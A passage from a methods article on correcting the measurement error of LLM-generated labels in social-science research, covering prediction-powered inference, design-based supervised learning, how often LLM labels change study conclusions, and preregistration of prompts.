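The original method can be less precise than using the human labels alone if the model's labels are poor. *PPI++* (2023) gives the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance, and reports that this is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) qualifies that claim. Estimating the weight adds noise, so model labels help only if their correlation with the human labels is above a minimum, which rises as the human sample shrinks. For normally distributed data with 100 human labels, the minimum is about 0.10.

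*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a planning rule in which the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For Oppose in run C, R² is 0.45, which means about 45% fewer human labels. The table applies these variances to a large corpus.

| Method | Interval with 400 human labels | Human labels for ±3 points |
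|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.5 points | about 900 |
| Misclassification formula, error rates from the subset | ±4.9 points | about 1,080 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points | about 530 |
| The same with a tuned weight | ±3.3 points | about 490 |

The misclassification formula does worse than the human labels alone because it discards the random subset's information about the share itself. With run A's labels, the tuned method would need about 450 human labels. Under this method, using the less accurate prompt requires about 40 extra human labels and does not bias the result.

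Comparing groups takes more human labels. To detect a five-point difference between two groups with shares near 30%, with 80% power, a researcher needs about 1,320 human labels per group without the model and about 720 with run C's labels. Chen and colleagues' formulas correct each group separately, so they also work when the model errs more on one group than the other.

### Design-based supervised learning

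Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the label is the outcome. It has four steps:

1. People label a sample of texts, each of which had a known, non-zero chance π of selection.
2. A statistical model learns from this sample to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. Each text's prediction g comes from a version of the model that did not use that text.
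3. Each text gets a pseudo-outcome. For texts outside the sample it is g, and for texts in the sample it is g + (Y − g)/π, where Y is the human label.
4. The researcher runs the regression on the pseudo-outcomes.

With 100 texts sampled from 10,000, π is 0.01. If g is 0.1 for a sampled text, its pseudo-outcome is 90.1 when the human label is yes and −9.9 when it is no. On average, these values equal the human labels however inaccurate g is, though the value for a single text is not meaningful. The researcher can also oversample rare or doubtful texts, as long as the selection probabilities are recorded. The second step can use any number of LLM labels per text, so the researcher can include labels from several runs or prompts.

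Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 classification tasks, using 100 human labels per task and an older open model, Flan-UL2. The table shows three of the tasks. Typical error is the root mean squared error of the estimated class shares.

| Task (LLM accuracy) | 95% intervals containing the truth, LLM only | Typical error: LLM only | Human labels only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (77.6%) | 0.6% | 9.2 points | 5.0 | 4.3 |
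| Emotion (70.3%) | 67.2% | 2.9 points | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity (56.6%) | 0.0% | 34.9 points | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The combined method's intervals contained the truth 94–96% of the time on all three. It gained almost nothing over human labels on toxicity, where the LLM was barely better than chance. On emotion, estimates from the uncorrected LLM labels were closer to the truth on average, but a third of their intervals missed it. Even with 90% accurate labels, uncorrected 95% intervals in a simulated regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

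### How often conclusions change

Researchers tested how LLM labels affect a study's conclusions, using 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets in published social science. They labelled the texts with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the two tests disagreed at the 5% level.

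| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall rate is half the sum of the other three, so that cases with and without a real difference count equally. GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate of the 18 models. The rate also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and factuality.

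Researchers can get nearly any result by choosing among configurations. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Choosing a suitable combination for each hypothesis could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3%. With only the seven best models, it could still produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses without one and hide 68.1% of the real differences.

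The researchers conclude that a few paraphrases are enough to make almost anything significant, but these rates come from switching models as well as prompts, and they partly reflect the number of tests. Even with perfect labels, 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The tests here are not independent because they share the same texts, so the chance would be lower by an unknown amount. The average false-positive rate across the 18 models, about 29%, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting favorable results.

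Prompting style had little effect on how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions. Whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief each accounted for at most 0.1% of the variation explained by the researchers' model of these errors. Error rates were highest near the threshold of statistical significance, but they remained high far from it.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, report the same problem in finance and political economy, where the choice of model and prompt changed the size, sign and significance of coefficients. They argue that researchers cannot tell which estimates to believe without a validation sample.

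The team also tested remedies. Correction methods sharply reduced false positives, in one case to the nominal 5% with 100 human labels, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and LLM labels did. The lowest overall error rate, about 20%, came from using 1,000 random human labels and no LLM.

The small datasets may explain part of this. The saving from model labels is R² multiplied by the share of texts that people have not labelled. If people have read 1,000 of 1,500 texts, an R² of 0.45 saves only 15%. With 1,000 read out of 50,000, it would save about 44%. The advice to spend the budget on human coders therefore looks sound for small corpora.

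The team used temperature 0 and one run per configuration, so the rates don't isolate rerun noise. The newest models it tested date from 2025, and another sample of texts could reverse the result of the test based on human labels.

### Contestable reference labels

All of these corrections move the estimate towards the human labels. The team that tested the 2,361 hypotheses dropped texts on which coders disagreed and then treated the remaining labels as free of error. Most studies can't drop those texts without changing the population they describe, and Nakamura and colleagues found that coders sometimes agree no more often than they would by chance.

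Suppose a second team of coders labels one in ten of the first team's Neutral posts as Oppose. The Oppose share rises from 30% to 34%, and the corrected estimate will reflect the labels of whichever team coded the subset. Neither interval accounts for the disagreement between the teams. Egami and colleagues list this sensitivity to the human labels as a limitation of their method.

Ludwig and colleagues answer the objection by defining the target as the measurement the researcher would accept given unlimited time and money. A corrected share then estimates what a particular codebook and set of coders would have found in the whole corpus. That is a reasonable target, but any claim about the share is then relative to the codebook. Where coders disagree often, the researcher can have two of them label the subset independently and report the corrected estimate under each. The gap between the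 two estimates shows how much uncertainty would remain however many texts the model labelled.

### One preregistered prompt or many

According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), researchers usually justify a prompt by saying that it follows the human coders' guidelines, comes from earlier literature, or did well in a test of several prompts. None of these reasons shows how much the final estimate depends on the choice of prompt.

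Preregistering a single prompt and model prevents researchers from picking the one that gives the result they want, but it doesn't correct that prompt's errors. If the researchers in the invented example had preregistered run C's wording, they would have reported 20.3% in good faith. A stricter proposal is to preregister the whole procedure and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model. Nobody will have checked how well the new model applies the codebook either, so such a study still needs human labels to check that model's output.

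Reporting the spread of estimates over many prompts shows how fragile a result is. Kotte recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt before drawing conclusions about shares. But a spread is not a confidence interval, and the true share can fall outside it, as it did when all 12 combinations in that study undercounted opposition to abortion. The width of the spread also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. One careless prompt can make a sound result look fragile, and using ten nearly identical prompts can hide how much a result depends on wording.

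The two approaches work better together. A researcher can preregister one main prompt, a fixed list of variants and the size of the human-labelled subset, then report the raw and corrected estimates for every prompt. The spread of the raw estimates shows how much the wording matters, and the researcher can check the correction by looking at how much the corrected estimates still differ. With a shared subset of 400 posts, the corrected Oppose shares from runs A and C would typically differ by about one point, compared with 3.7 points before correction. A much larger gap after correction would suggest that the subset is not a random sample or that its model labels came from a different run.
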